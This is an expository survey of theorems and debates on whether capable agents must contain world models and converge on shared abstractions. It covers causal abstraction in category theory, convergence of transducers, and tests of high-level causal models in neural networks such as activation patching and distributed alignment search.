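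The method is to offer the agent bets. For example, before pressing a heater switch in a cold room 100 times, the agent must bet on whether the switch will warm the room at most k times or more than k times. If the switch works 70% of the time, a good agent will change its bet when k is near 70. For P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error in the probability estimated this way is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.092 if δ = 0.5. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model, as long as it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next step, its choices give no useful bounds on these probabilities.

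In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

The recovered model contains less causal information than the one from the 2024 theorem. It predicts the results of actions, but it generally doesn't determine the direction of causation between two variables at the same moment, such as the temperature and the sensor reading. An agent that can pursue new goals therefore needs less causal knowledge than one that can cope with every shift in its environment.

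The 2025 proof assumes an agent that never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, provided that δ is below one half. The reason for this limit is that an agent that flips a coin to choose its side of a bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

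Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average. If the agent picks the wrong side of a bet with probability w, and the right side wins with probability ½ + m, it loses a fraction

w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the success it could have had. If m is 0.25 and the agent loses only 2%, it can pick the wrong side only 3% of the time. Low average regret thus forces mostly correct choices on all but the closest bets. Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that they need memories that distinguish between histories with different likely futures.

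Another of Nayebi's results comes closer to showing that agents converge on the same concepts. Under certain minimality assumptions, two agents whose regret approaches zero must sort situations into the same classes, up to relabelling. But the classes reflect only distinctions that matter for the agents' decisions. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states if its goals never test the difference.

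Real agents are usually good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent's choices alone then aren't enough to determine which model is true.

### The variables come first

All the theorems that recover a model from an agent's choices start from a fixed list of variables or states and recover only the arrows and probabilities. Suppose one researcher describes the gas box by its temperature T and the sensor reading S, and another describes it by T and W, where W is whether the sensor is right. If T causes S and the sensor's errors are independent of the temperature, the first researcher's graph has an arrow from T to S, but the second's has no arrow because T and W are independent.

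If an agent can cope with every shift in both descriptions, the first researcher will recover T → S from its choices, and the second will recover two unconnected variables. Both graphs are correct, but the agent's choices don't show which pair of variables it uses, or whether it uses either.

The theorems also give no reason to expect small summaries. Applied to the molecules of a gas, the 2024 theorem requires an agent that can cope with a shift in any molecule, and it yields a causal model of all the molecules that matter to that agent. Temperature appears in the model only if someone includes it among the variables. Interventions on temperature must also be unambiguous, unlike interventions on total cholesterol. The theorems therefore imply that agents will converge on a graph once the variables are fixed, but not that they will choose the same high-level variables.

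### Goals, senses and scale

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that two systems that share abstractions do so almost entirely because the systems are similar. The main example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square.

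Both systems see the whole grid and have to use short programs. A would probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", while B would develop "rim" and "inner square". If long programs were allowed, A might not need categories, because it could store a separate rule for each pixel. Senses matter too, since a system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue".

One could defend the hypothesis by limiting it to agents with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. But Harwood objects that it would then be close to the trivial claim that identical systems converge. Soto had made a similar argument earlier, using the example of a creature that cares only about the position of one particle.

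One commenter replied that systems do need to share most of their environment, but that sufficiently capable ones don't need similar goals or senses. Weaker agents may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, while a highly capable general-purpose agent should be able to use nearly all of them. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but concepts for both became useful as human capabilities grew. An agent could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but this would take exponentially more computation or data.

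The same commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if general-purpose agents with different goals failed to converge. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, but only with an independent measure of how general an agent is. Without one, a defender could say that any agents that failed to converge weren't capable enough.

The pixel game is a weak counterexample to the theory of natural latents. Each game starts from a random grid. If the pixels are independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other part, so the only natural latent is a constant. The concept "top half" comes from A's scoring rule, so the theory doesn't predict that B would learn it. The game does show that an agent may need concepts that aren't natural.

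Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board, so that A has to learn B's categories to predict B's moves. Natural latents support this reply, which treats one agent's goals as part of the world that other agents have to model. Suppose either A or B completes each board perfectly, and an observer sees the finished boards. The two target patterns differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, and any one of these pixels reveals who played to an observer who knows both patterns. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those pixels.

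Harwood's honeybee example is harder to answer. Bees dance to tell each other where to find flowers, and humans have learned to understand the dance, but only after years of study by people who specifically wanted to. This fits claim 1c, that general-purpose learners can acquire any natural abstraction once they need it, but it doesn't show that different minds converge by default.

A commenter also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons, but he thinks it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment. If he is right, agents may converge on the concepts of physics but not on those that depend on how a particular mind works, which may include some human values.

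Harwood reports a proposal, from a conversation with Alex Altair, to measure how different two agents' goals must be before their abstractions differ much. The hypothesis could still hold despite the pixel game if small changes in goals changed abstractions only slightly, and only extremely different goals led to very different abstractions. Harwood knew of no work that had tested this.

A further objection is that useful summaries depend on the scale at which an observer interacts with the world. For instance, the entropy of a gas in statistical mechanics depends on how finely one divides the possible states of its molecules, and the laws of motion don't determine that choice. People also produce most of the data that neural networks learn from, using instruments suited to human senses and interests. Networks that learn similar concepts from photographs and text may therefore be converging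 on a human-scale picture of the world. A network that learned only from quantum simulations might develop concepts that don't translate easily into ours.

The theory of natural latents partly answers this objection, because relabelling the states of each region without losing detail changes nothing. But the size of the regions can matter, so translation may be guaranteed between two observers who work at the same scale but not between two who work at different scales.

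### What learning costs

Even if all competent agents shared a model, training might not produce such agents, or might need far too much data. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. So without further assumptions, an agent that sees only pairs of temperatures and sensor readings can't learn to cope with every shift, however strongly training rewards it for doing so.

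The amount of data is a separate problem. There are about 10.5 million ways to fix all but one of 20 two-valued variables. An agent that can generalise doesn't need to practise on all of these interventions, but the theorem doesn't show how it could generalise from a few.

Learning theory studies this problem partly by counting the hypotheses a learner considers. In the pixel game there are 2³⁶ possible target patterns, and a learner that considers all of them has to check the colour of all 36 pixels. A learner that considers only 16 patterns may need to check as few as 4 well-chosen pixels, but it can't learn any other pattern.

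Learning from little data requires a short list of candidate concepts, as Wentworth's argument about babies and apples also suggested. But two learners with different lists could each learn quickly in environments that suit them. Supporting the natural abstraction hypothesis would require showing that most practical learners have natural latents on their lists. The translatability theorem can't show this, because it assumes the agents already agree on the full distribution of the observables.

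## What category theory contributes

The theorems about capable agents take a list of variables as given, so they don't connect two agents who describe the world with different lists. Connecting them requires maps between models, and category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies maps and how they combine. It suits causal abstraction because every definition of causal abstraction requires that two routes from a detailed model to a high-level result agree.

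### Random processes as arrows

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. In a longer chain, the result is the same whichever adjacent pair is combined first. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged.

In the category that matters most here, each object is a finite set of values and each arrow is a random process. A process f from A to B gives a probability f(b | a) to every output b for every input a. Two processes combine by summing over what happens in between:

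(g after f)(c | a) = Σ_b g(c | b) · f(b | a)

A sensor on the gas box is an arrow from {hot, cold} to {hot, cold} that gives the correct reading nine times in ten. If a faulty radio link then flips the reading one time in ten, the combined process is correct with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

Random processes also form a Markov category, which means one can run them side by side, copy a value and discard a value, subject to a few rules. For example, copying a value and discarding one of the copies must change nothing, and running a process and discarding its output must be the same as discarding its input. The rules also make it possible to define determinism without mentioning probabilities. A process is deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running it twice. A coin flip fails this test because two copies of one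 flip always match, while two separate flips match only half the time.

### Causal models as functors

A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another and preserves how arrows combine. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses functors to separate the shape of a causal model from its probabilities.

The first step is to turn a causal DAG into a diagram. Each variable becomes a wire, and its mechanism becomes a box whose input wires are the variable's parents. For a gas with two sensors, one box with no inputs produces the temperature T. The wire for T splits in two, and each branch enters a box that produces a sensor reading. All the diagrams built by joining these boxes and copying or discarding wires form a Markov category.

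A causal model is a functor that fills in the empty boxes by assigning a set of values to each wire and a random process to each box. Because a functor preserves how arrows combine, these choices also fix the probabilities for every larger diagram.

To intervene on the first sensor S₁, we remove its box and leave its wire as an input. The diagram from S₁ to T then discards the input and produces T from its own box, so the gas is hot with probability 0.5 whatever the sensor reads. This prediction is correct when someone changes the reading by holding a match to the sensor. To predict the temperature from an observed reading, we need Bayes' rule as well as the boxes.

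Englberger and Dhami show that a model's interventional distributions correspond exactly to the diagrams that use each box at most once. A diagram that used a sensor's box twice would describe two separate readings, but the model has a variable for only one.

### Abstraction as a commuting square

Two functors F and G from the same category can fill the same diagrams in different ways. A natural transformation α from F to G converts one filling into the other. It has an arrow α_A from F(A) to G(A) for every object A, and for every arrow f from A to B it satisfies

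F(f), then α_B = α_A, then G(f)

If we draw the four arrows as a square, this condition means that both paths around it give the same result. Category theorists then say that the square commutes.

Englberger and Dhami define a causal abstraction with one functor and one natural transformation. The functor runs from the high-level diagrams to the low-level ones, so each high-level variable corresponds to a group of low-level variables, and each high-level box to a low-level diagram. The natural transformation τ consists of deterministic maps from the values of each group to the values of its high-level variable. Its square commutes if, for every high-level variable Y,

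low-level mechanism for Y, then τ = τ on the parents of Y, then high-level mechanism for Y

For example, suppose a room is warm, hot or cold each day, and today's state influences tomorrow's. A high-level model merges "warm" and "hot" into "not cold".

| Today | Tomorrow 1 | Tomorrow 2 | Tomorrow 3 | Tomorrow not cold | Tomorrow cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
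| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rows for states 1 and 2 differ, but both become (0.7, 0.3) after merging. The square therefore commutes if the high-level mechanism gives (0.7, 0.3) after a day that is not cold and (0.4, 0.6) after a cold one. Setting today's state to "not cold" has the same effect on whether tomorrow is cold, whether one does it by choosing state 1 or state 2.

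If we change the second row to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), it becomes (0.8, 0.2) after merging. A high-level model that keeps (0.7, 0.3) now has an error of 0.1 for state 2. We measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Changing the high-level row to (0.75, 0.25) reduces the largest error to 0.05. No other row does better, because the two merged rows are 0.1 apart.

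Englberger and Dhami prove that the allowed high-level graphs are those one can reach by merging variables and by deleting variables that have at most one child, connecting each deleted variable's parents to its child. The temperature of the gas has two children, the two sensors, so the rule forbids deleting it. If it were deleted, an arrow from the first sensor to the second would still reproduce the joint distribution of their readings. But the arrow would wrongly imply that forcing the first sensor to read "hot" makes the second read "hot" with probability 0.82, when the true probability is 0.5. They also prove that one can apply Pearl's do-calculus (a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from other distributions) to any allowed graph, including one with hidden common causes, and get valid conclusions about the low-level system. A scientist can then reason with a coarse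 graph without knowing the detailed one.

The maps in τ merge values that have the same effects. Englberger and Dhami also consider reversing the natural transformation, which merges values that respond to their causes in the same way. A reversed map turns "not cold" back into a random choice between states 1 and 2, with probabilities that must not depend on the cause. The first two rows of the table fail, because state 1 makes up 2/7 of "not cold" in one row and 6/7 in the other. Rows of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) would pass, because state 1 makes up a third of "not cold" in both.

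This removes a weakness of causal feature learning, whose rule for grouping outputs separates two responses even when one is always half as likely as the other. It also allows a simpler model of voters who see the same advertisements. Suppose an advertisement doubles every voter's odds of voting yes, from 1:1 to 2:1 for one voter and from 1:3 to 2:3 for another. If exactly one of them votes yes, it is the first voter with probability 3/4, whether or not the voters saw the advertisement. The number of yes votes therefore contains all the information the votes provide about the advertisement, even though the voters started with different opinions.

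### Questions and mechanisms

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies most of the earlier definitions by making explicit the questions, called queries, on which the two levels must agree. A query might concern the effect of setting some variables, or what would have happened under several different interventions with the same background noise. An abstraction is then a natural transformation between the two models' answers.

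The scheme includes two ways of matching queries. A downward abstraction translates each high-level query into a low-level one, with the values left open. In the example of 99 voters in three groups, "What happens if we set the first group's total?" becomes "What happens if we set the votes of its 33 members?" An upward abstraction translates low-level queries, with the values filled in, into high-level ones. The 33 votes can be set in 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, ways, which correspond to only 34 possible totals. Lorenz and Tull prove that a downward abstraction produces an upward one whenever its summaries reach every high-level value. The exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues are upward abstractions. Constructive abstraction, in which separate clusters of low-level variables correspond to high-level ones, is usually presented as upward too, but Lorenz and Tull show that it is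 equivalent to a downward abstraction.

They also introduce a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction. Every high-level mechanism must correspond to a diagram of low-level mechanisms, and joining these diagrams must give exactly the low-level diagram for each query.

Two levels can agree on every query without meeting this condition. Suppose U and V are fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1. Let A be 1 when U and V differ, and let B be 1 when A and U differ, so that B equals V unless someone intervenes. A high-level model that describes A and B as two unconnected fair coins is correct when nobody intervenes. It is also correct when someone sets A, because B then depends on the fair coin U, and when someone sets B or both. But in the low-level diagram, a single box for U feeds both A and B. If each high-level box becomes its own low-level piece, both pieces need a box for U, so the assembled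 diagram contains two flips of U instead of one.

The agreement in this example is a coincidence. If V is 1 with probability 0.6, then B is 1 with probability 0.6 when nobody intervenes but only 0.5 when someone sets A, and no model with only A and B can match both probabilities. Mechanism-level abstraction rules out such coincidences, much as structural independence does in factored space models.

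The same example casts doubt on Englberger and Dhami's main theorem, which states that their categorical definition is equivalent to agreement on all interventions for ordinary causal models with probabilities. The two levels in the example agree on all interventions, but Englberger and Dhami's rules forbid deleting U because it is a common cause of A and B. Agreement therefore doesn't seem to be enough to satisfy their definition, at least if the high-level A and B have to correspond to the low-level A and B. Lorenz and Tull also report that the definition needs a correction and then matches the mechanism-level notion. They leave open how many ordinary examples of abstraction meet this stricter condition.

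Some useful high-level variables don't correspond to separate clusters of low-level variables. For example, the low-level variables might be a ball's horizontal and vertical positions, and the high-level variables its positions along the two diagonals. Englberger and Dhami present such a case as a strong τ-abstraction that isn't constructive, which would refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture. But a strong τ-abstraction needs a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention, and no intervention on the horizontal and vertical positions sets one diagonal position while leaving the other free. Lorenz and Tull handle such cases by allowing more general interventions. They rewrite the model in terms of the diagonals, intervene there, and translate the result back, which usually changes several low-level mechanisms.

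Their scheme also applies outside ordinary probability. For example, a classical causal model can be the high-level description of a low-level quantum circuit, whose states can't be copied.

### Chaining abstractions

The categorical definitions make it easy to combine abstractions. If one abstraction turns 99 votes into three group totals, and another turns the three totals into a single total, their commuting squares join along the shared side to form a larger commuting square. Lorenz and Tull prove this for both downward and upward abstractions, so nobody has to check separately that the single total agrees with the individual votes.

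For approximate abstractions one also needs to know what happens to the errors. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) studied this with enriched categories, in which the arrows between two objects can have extra structure, such as a distance between them. With total variation as the distance, a short argument shows that errors at most add up. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the low-, middle- and high-level mechanisms, let s be the summary from low to middle, and let t be the summary from middle to high. Write "M₁; s" for running M₁ and then s, and let d be the largest total variation distance over all inputs. Suppose that

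d(M₁; s, s; M₂) ≤ ε₁ and d(M₂; t, t; M₃) ≤ ε₂

Then, going by way of the middle level,

d(M₁; s; t, s; t; M₃) ≤ d(M₁; s; t, s; M₂; t) + d(s; M₂; t, s; t; M₃) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

The last step holds because running t afterwards can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, and running s beforehand only changes which inputs we compare. So if the first summary has an error of 0.05 and the second 0.1, the combined error is at most 0.15.

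Total variation avoids the problem that a small error in an object's speed can become a large error in its kinetic energy, but it does so by ignoring how far apart the values are. It treats a prediction that is off by 1 joule as just as bad as one that is off by 200 joules.

Errors also build up when a model runs for many steps, so a small error in every square doesn't guarantee accurate long-range predictions. Suppose a working lamp fails each day with probability 0.01, but in the high-level model it never fails. The error is 0.01 for one day, but the probability that the lamp has failed by the end of 300 days is about 0.95.

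### The largest shared variable as a pushout

A commuting square tests a proposed summary but doesn't help us find one, and a summary can pass the test while preserving no information. If we merge all the values of every variable into a single value, every square commutes, because both routes lead to that value. Any two causal models therefore have a high-level model in common, if only this trivial one. To show that different learners share something of interest, we need the most informative abstraction they have in common.

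Category theorists define such best objects by universal properties, which describe an object by how it relates to all its competitors. One of these properties picks out the largest exactly redundant variable, the most informative one that X₁ and X₂ each determine. Let S be the set of pairs that can occur together, leaving out any values that never occur at all:

S = {(x₁, x₂) : P(x₁, x₂) > 0}

The two projections from S are the functions p₁ and p₂, which pick out the first and second member of each pair. Exact redundancy, Λ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) with probability 1, is then the same as requiring

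g₁(p₁(s)) = g₂(p₂(s)) for every pair s in S

The pushout of p₁ and p₂ is a set Q with functions f₁ from X₁ to Q and f₂ from X₂ to Q that meet this requirement and that every competitor factors through. For any other Λ, g₁ and g₂ that meet it, there is exactly one function h from Q to Λ with

g₁ = h after f₁ and g₂ = h after f₂

The value in Q therefore determines every exactly redundant variable, and is itself exactly redundant, so it is the largest one.

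We construct Q by listing all the values of X₁ and X₂ together and gluing x₁ to x₂ whenever the pair is in S. Each glued piece becomes one element of Q. Any competing g₁ and g₂ must agree on values that are glued together, so they have one output per piece, and h maps each piece to that output. The pieces are the connected components of the graph that gives the Gács–Körner common part, so Q is that common part, which is the block label in the table with two separate blocks.

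The pushout therefore has the same weakness as the common part. Any probability in the corners of the table, however small, joins all eight values into one piece and reduces Q to a single point. The theorems about approximate natural latents can tolerate such noise, but the universal property has no approximate version, because it requires two functions to be exactly equal.

One could also try to treat latents as limits. In a causal fork X₁ ← Λ → X₂, the latent has an arrow to each observable, and the limit is the universal object with arrows to both. If the arrows are functions, the limit is the whole pair (X₁, X₂), which mediates between the observables but isn't a small summary. If the arrows are random processes, there is generally no limit, because the separate processes that produce each observable don't determine their joint distribution. For example, two fair coins could be independent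 or always equal.

A better choice is the limit of all the mediators, ordered by how informative they are. This is the most informative variable that every mediator determines, and it equals the exact natural latent whenever one exists. But this definition also fails when there is noise. In the table with filled corners, the label read from X₁ and the label read from X₂ are both perfect mediators. Any variable that both labels determine must be constant, so the limit is constant. It isn't a mediator, because a constant doesn't explain why X₁ and X₂ are related.

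### Agents with different causal models

Another approach accepts that agents' causal models differ and studies what the agents can communicate to each other. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) argue that every causal model is imperfect and subjective, and that it is a mistake to ask for the one true causal description of a system. In their framework, two agents can communicate if their models share an abstraction that is consistent with both models under interventions.

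Suppose Alice's model of a room distinguishes warm, hot and cold, while Bob's distinguishes not cold, chilly and freezing. Their shared abstraction distinguishes only "cold" and "not cold". Alice knows that after a certain intervention the room is warm with probability 0.2, hot with probability 0.5 and cold with probability 0.3. In the shared abstraction, this becomes 0.7 for "not cold" and 0.3 for "cold". To express this in his own variables, Bob has to divide the 0.3 between chilly and freezing using his own model. If he then passes the result to Carol, she receives Alice's knowledge filtered through Bob's model as well as her own.

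D'Acunto and Battiloro describe networks of such agents with sheaves and cosheaves. A sheaf on a network assigns data to every agent and link, with maps from each agent's data to the data on its links, and a cosheaf has maps in the opposite direction. The data are each agent's causal knowledge, meaning the probability distributions its model predicts with and without interventions. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses sheaves similarly for networks of AI agents that reason about causes at different scales.

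These frameworks describe how knowledge passes between agents once they are linked, but they don't predict which links will exist. Unless one excludes the abstraction that merges everything, it links any two agents without conveying anything useful. The natural abstraction hypothesis further claims that most agents have rich links, which the sheaf construction doesn't imply.

D'Acunto and Battiloro's formal definitions also differ from those of the other two papers. Their functor fills a diagram with only one arrow, from all the noise variables to all the variables in the model, and their definition of an intervention requires that the noise can be recovered from the variables. Category theory has unified many definitions of causal abstraction, but these categorical definitions have not yet been unified with each other. Lorenz and Tull note that D'Acunto and Battiloro's approach is based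 on a different kind of abstraction, and that its connection with their own still has to be worked out.

### Convergence between transducers

To prove convergence, we need a theorem that models with similar behaviour have similar structure. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, looks for such theorems about transducers, which are machines with hidden states. At each step a transducer receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state. Its interface is the probability of each output sequence given each action sequence.

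A reduction merges states of a transducer so that a square commutes, as in the room example. Merged states must give the same probability to each combination of output and next merged state. In an ε-reduction, these probabilities and those of the initial state may be off by up to ε in total variation distance. Cifuentes proves that the errors of chained ε-reductions add. The main question is whether all transducers with the same interface, or nearly the same one, reduce to a common smallest transducer.

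For ordinary transducers they may not, and the gas box shows why. Suppose the temperature never changes, and someone reads one sensor again and again. One model has two hidden states, hot and cold, and begins in either with probability one half. Another model has no temperature and remembers only n, the number of "hot" readings so far minus the number of "cold" ones. It predicts that the next reading will be "hot" with probability

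(0.9 · 9ⁿ + 0.1) / (9ⁿ + 1)

The probability of a "hot" reading is 0.5 at the start and 0.82 after a single "hot" reading, so the two models make identical predictions. But they don't reduce to a common model. The second always begins in the same state, so a common model would have to as well, and hot and cold would have to merge into that state. They can't merge, because one gives a "hot" reading with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Allowing errors doesn't help, since for any common model at least one of the two reductions has an error of 0.25 or more. Cifuentes gives another simple interface for which no single transducer is within an error of less than 0.5 of every other transducer.

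There are better results for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and which allow negative numbers where ordinary transducers have probabilities. The smallest linear transducer comes from the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every possible continuation, and whose entries are the probabilities of the two together. Its dimension is the number of independent rows. In the gas example, a sequence with h "hot" and c "cold" readings has probability

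½ · 0.9ʰ · 0.1ᶜ + ½ · 0.1ʰ · 0.9ᶜ

so every row is a combination of the same two rows and the dimension is 2. All the smallest linear transducers for an interface are the same up to an invertible change of coordinates. But this leaves the two temperatures with no special status, since their sum and difference are equally good coordinates. It is the same ambiguity that mixed up the gear's speed and temperature.

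Cifuentes proves that this form of convergence still holds when agents disagree slightly. If an interface has a finite-dimensional linear transducer, the smallest linear transducers of all sufficiently close interfaces reduce to it with an error of at most 2Γε, where ε is the distance between the interfaces and Γ is a constant that depends on the original interface. This improves on the translatability theorem for natural latents, which requires the agents to agree exactly about the observables.

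But the distance is very strict, because it covers output sequences of every length. Suppose one learner estimates the sensor's accuracy at 0.90 and another at 0.91. Over a long enough run of readings, their predictions become almost completely distinguishable, so the distance between their interfaces approaches 1 and the theorem doesn't apply as stated. The construction seems to need only that the probabilities of individual sequences are close. Here those probabilities differ by at most about 0.02, and Γ can be about 9, which would give an error bound of just under 0.4 on a scale where the initial state has length 1.

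Predictive transducers also have a unique smallest version for each interface. A transducer is predictive if its hidden state doesn't help predict the future once the history is known. The smallest one merges all histories that lead to the same predictions. For the gas, it is the model that remembers n, which has infinitely many states, none of them a temperature. Each state corresponds to a degree of belief that the gas is hot, such as 0.9 when n is 1 and 0.9986 when n is 3. The model with two temperatures isn't predictive, because knowing the temperature would improve on predictions made from the readings alone. Learners that converge in this sense therefore share beliefs about the temperature, and the theorem doesn't cover learners that keep only the temperature itself.

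Small disagreements can also prevent this convergence. Cifuentes constructs interfaces that differ by only 2⁻ⁿ but whose smallest predictive transducers can't be reduced from one to the other with an error below one half. This happens because some very rare histories lead to very different futures. A stricter distance, which compares the predictions after every possible history, restores the result. If two interfaces are within ε of each other by this distance, an ε-reduction exists whenever ε < Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest difference between the predictions of any two distinct states.

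In one of Cifuentes's examples, a three-state process stays in its current state with probability one half and is otherwise equally likely to move to either of the other two. Δ is then 1/6, so the theorem covers disagreements of up to 1/12 about the initial state. For the repeated sensor readings, one more "hot" reading after many in a row hardly changes the prediction, so Δ is zero and the theorem covers no disagreement.

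Cifuentes offers these results as partial support for the idea that neural networks converge, assuming that networks contain these kinds of transducers. Earlier experiments found structure like that of predictive transducers inside networks, but Cifuentes knows of none that found a linear transducer.

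## Testing whether a neural network implements a high-level causal model

It is easier to look for a concept in a neural network than in the Pacific Ocean, where nobody can rerun last week with different wind. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it repeatedly on the same input, set any of its activations (the numbers its neurons produce) to any value, and record everything that changes. A known equation gives each activation in terms of earlier ones, with no noise and no hidden common causes. A network is therefore a structural causal model whose low-level variables are its activations, and researchers can intervene on it exactly. Whether it also has a correct high-level causal model small enough for people to understand is an open question.

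An older approach is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows only a statistical connection, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. To show that a variable plays a causal role, one has to change it.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, which a particular group of neurons represents, and then adds c. To test this, we run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 6, 8), for which it outputs 6 and 18. We then run the base input again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the ones they had on the source input, and compute the later layers as usual. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

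In the high-level model, the same swap gives a + b the value 10 from the source and leaves c at 3 from the base, so the model predicts 13. Other outputs would suggest that the neurons have other roles:

| Output after the swap | What the swapped neurons seem to carry |
|---|---|
| 13 | a + b |
| 9 | a alone |
| 10 | b alone |
| 15 | b + c |
| 18 | All three numbers |
| 6 | Nothing that the later layers use |

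A single match could be a coincidence, so we repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output equals the high-level model's) / (all swaps tested)

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats this score as a special case of approximate causal abstraction. If the error is 0 when two outputs are equal and 1 otherwise, the accuracy is one minus the average error. The paper also points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, and the choice affects the score. If a + b were the same for both inputs in every pair, neurons that had no effect on the output would score 100%.

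A network can get a perfect score without computing a + b. It might store a and b in separate neurons and add all three numbers in its last step. Swapping both neurons would still give 13, and the high-level model would still be a correct constructive abstraction, because the later layers depend on the two neurons only through their sum. Only swapping one neuron without the other, which gives 9 or 10, would show that the network stores the numbers separately.

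### Variables spread over many neurons

Early tests of this kind assumed that each high-level variable has its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this can go wrong with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

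h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we guess that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. The high-level model now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts "true". But the network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and outputs "false".

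The swap fails for only this one of the 16 possible pairs, so the wrong guess has an accuracy of 94%. A network that always output "false" would score 75% on the same pairs. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless one knows what a bad hypothesis would score.

The variables are present in the network, but each is spread over both neurons. If we rotate the activations by 20 degrees, we get

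y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

and swapping y₁ instead of h₁ gives the predicted output for every pair.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. Let R be a rotation of a layer's activations h. The intervention rotates the activations for both inputs, copies a few chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back:

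new h = R⁻¹(R · h_base, with the chosen coordinates taken from R · h_source)

Gradient descent adjusts only R, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the outputs after the swaps match the high-level model's predictions. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and also used training to set the number of coordinates for each variable.

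In a 2023 experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The high-level model had one binary variable, for whether the first word implies the second, and distributed alignment search found a rotation with 100% accuracy. But the coordinates for this variable could be split into one part for each word, so the language model stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. In a smaller network that judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, the variables for equality could not be split this way, so that network seemed to represent the relation itself.

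### Why any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it along straight directions in activation space. The claim that networks do so is called the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it, and there are apparent exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

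- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

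Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an invertible map under which every interchange intervention has the result the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers (the standard design for language models) with random weights. The third can fail in principle for models with very large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

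In the adder, for example, suppose the network computes a + b first, but we want a map that makes it look as though it computes b + c first. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the map can recover the whole input from them. It then writes b + c in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. When we swap the first coordinate, we combine b + c = 14 from the source with the record of (1, 2, 3) from the base. No real input produces this combination, since 2 + 3 is 5, so the map can turn it back into any activations we like. We choose activations that the later layers turn into 15, because the false hypothesis predicts 1 + 14. The map therefore computes b + c itself and uses the network only for a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

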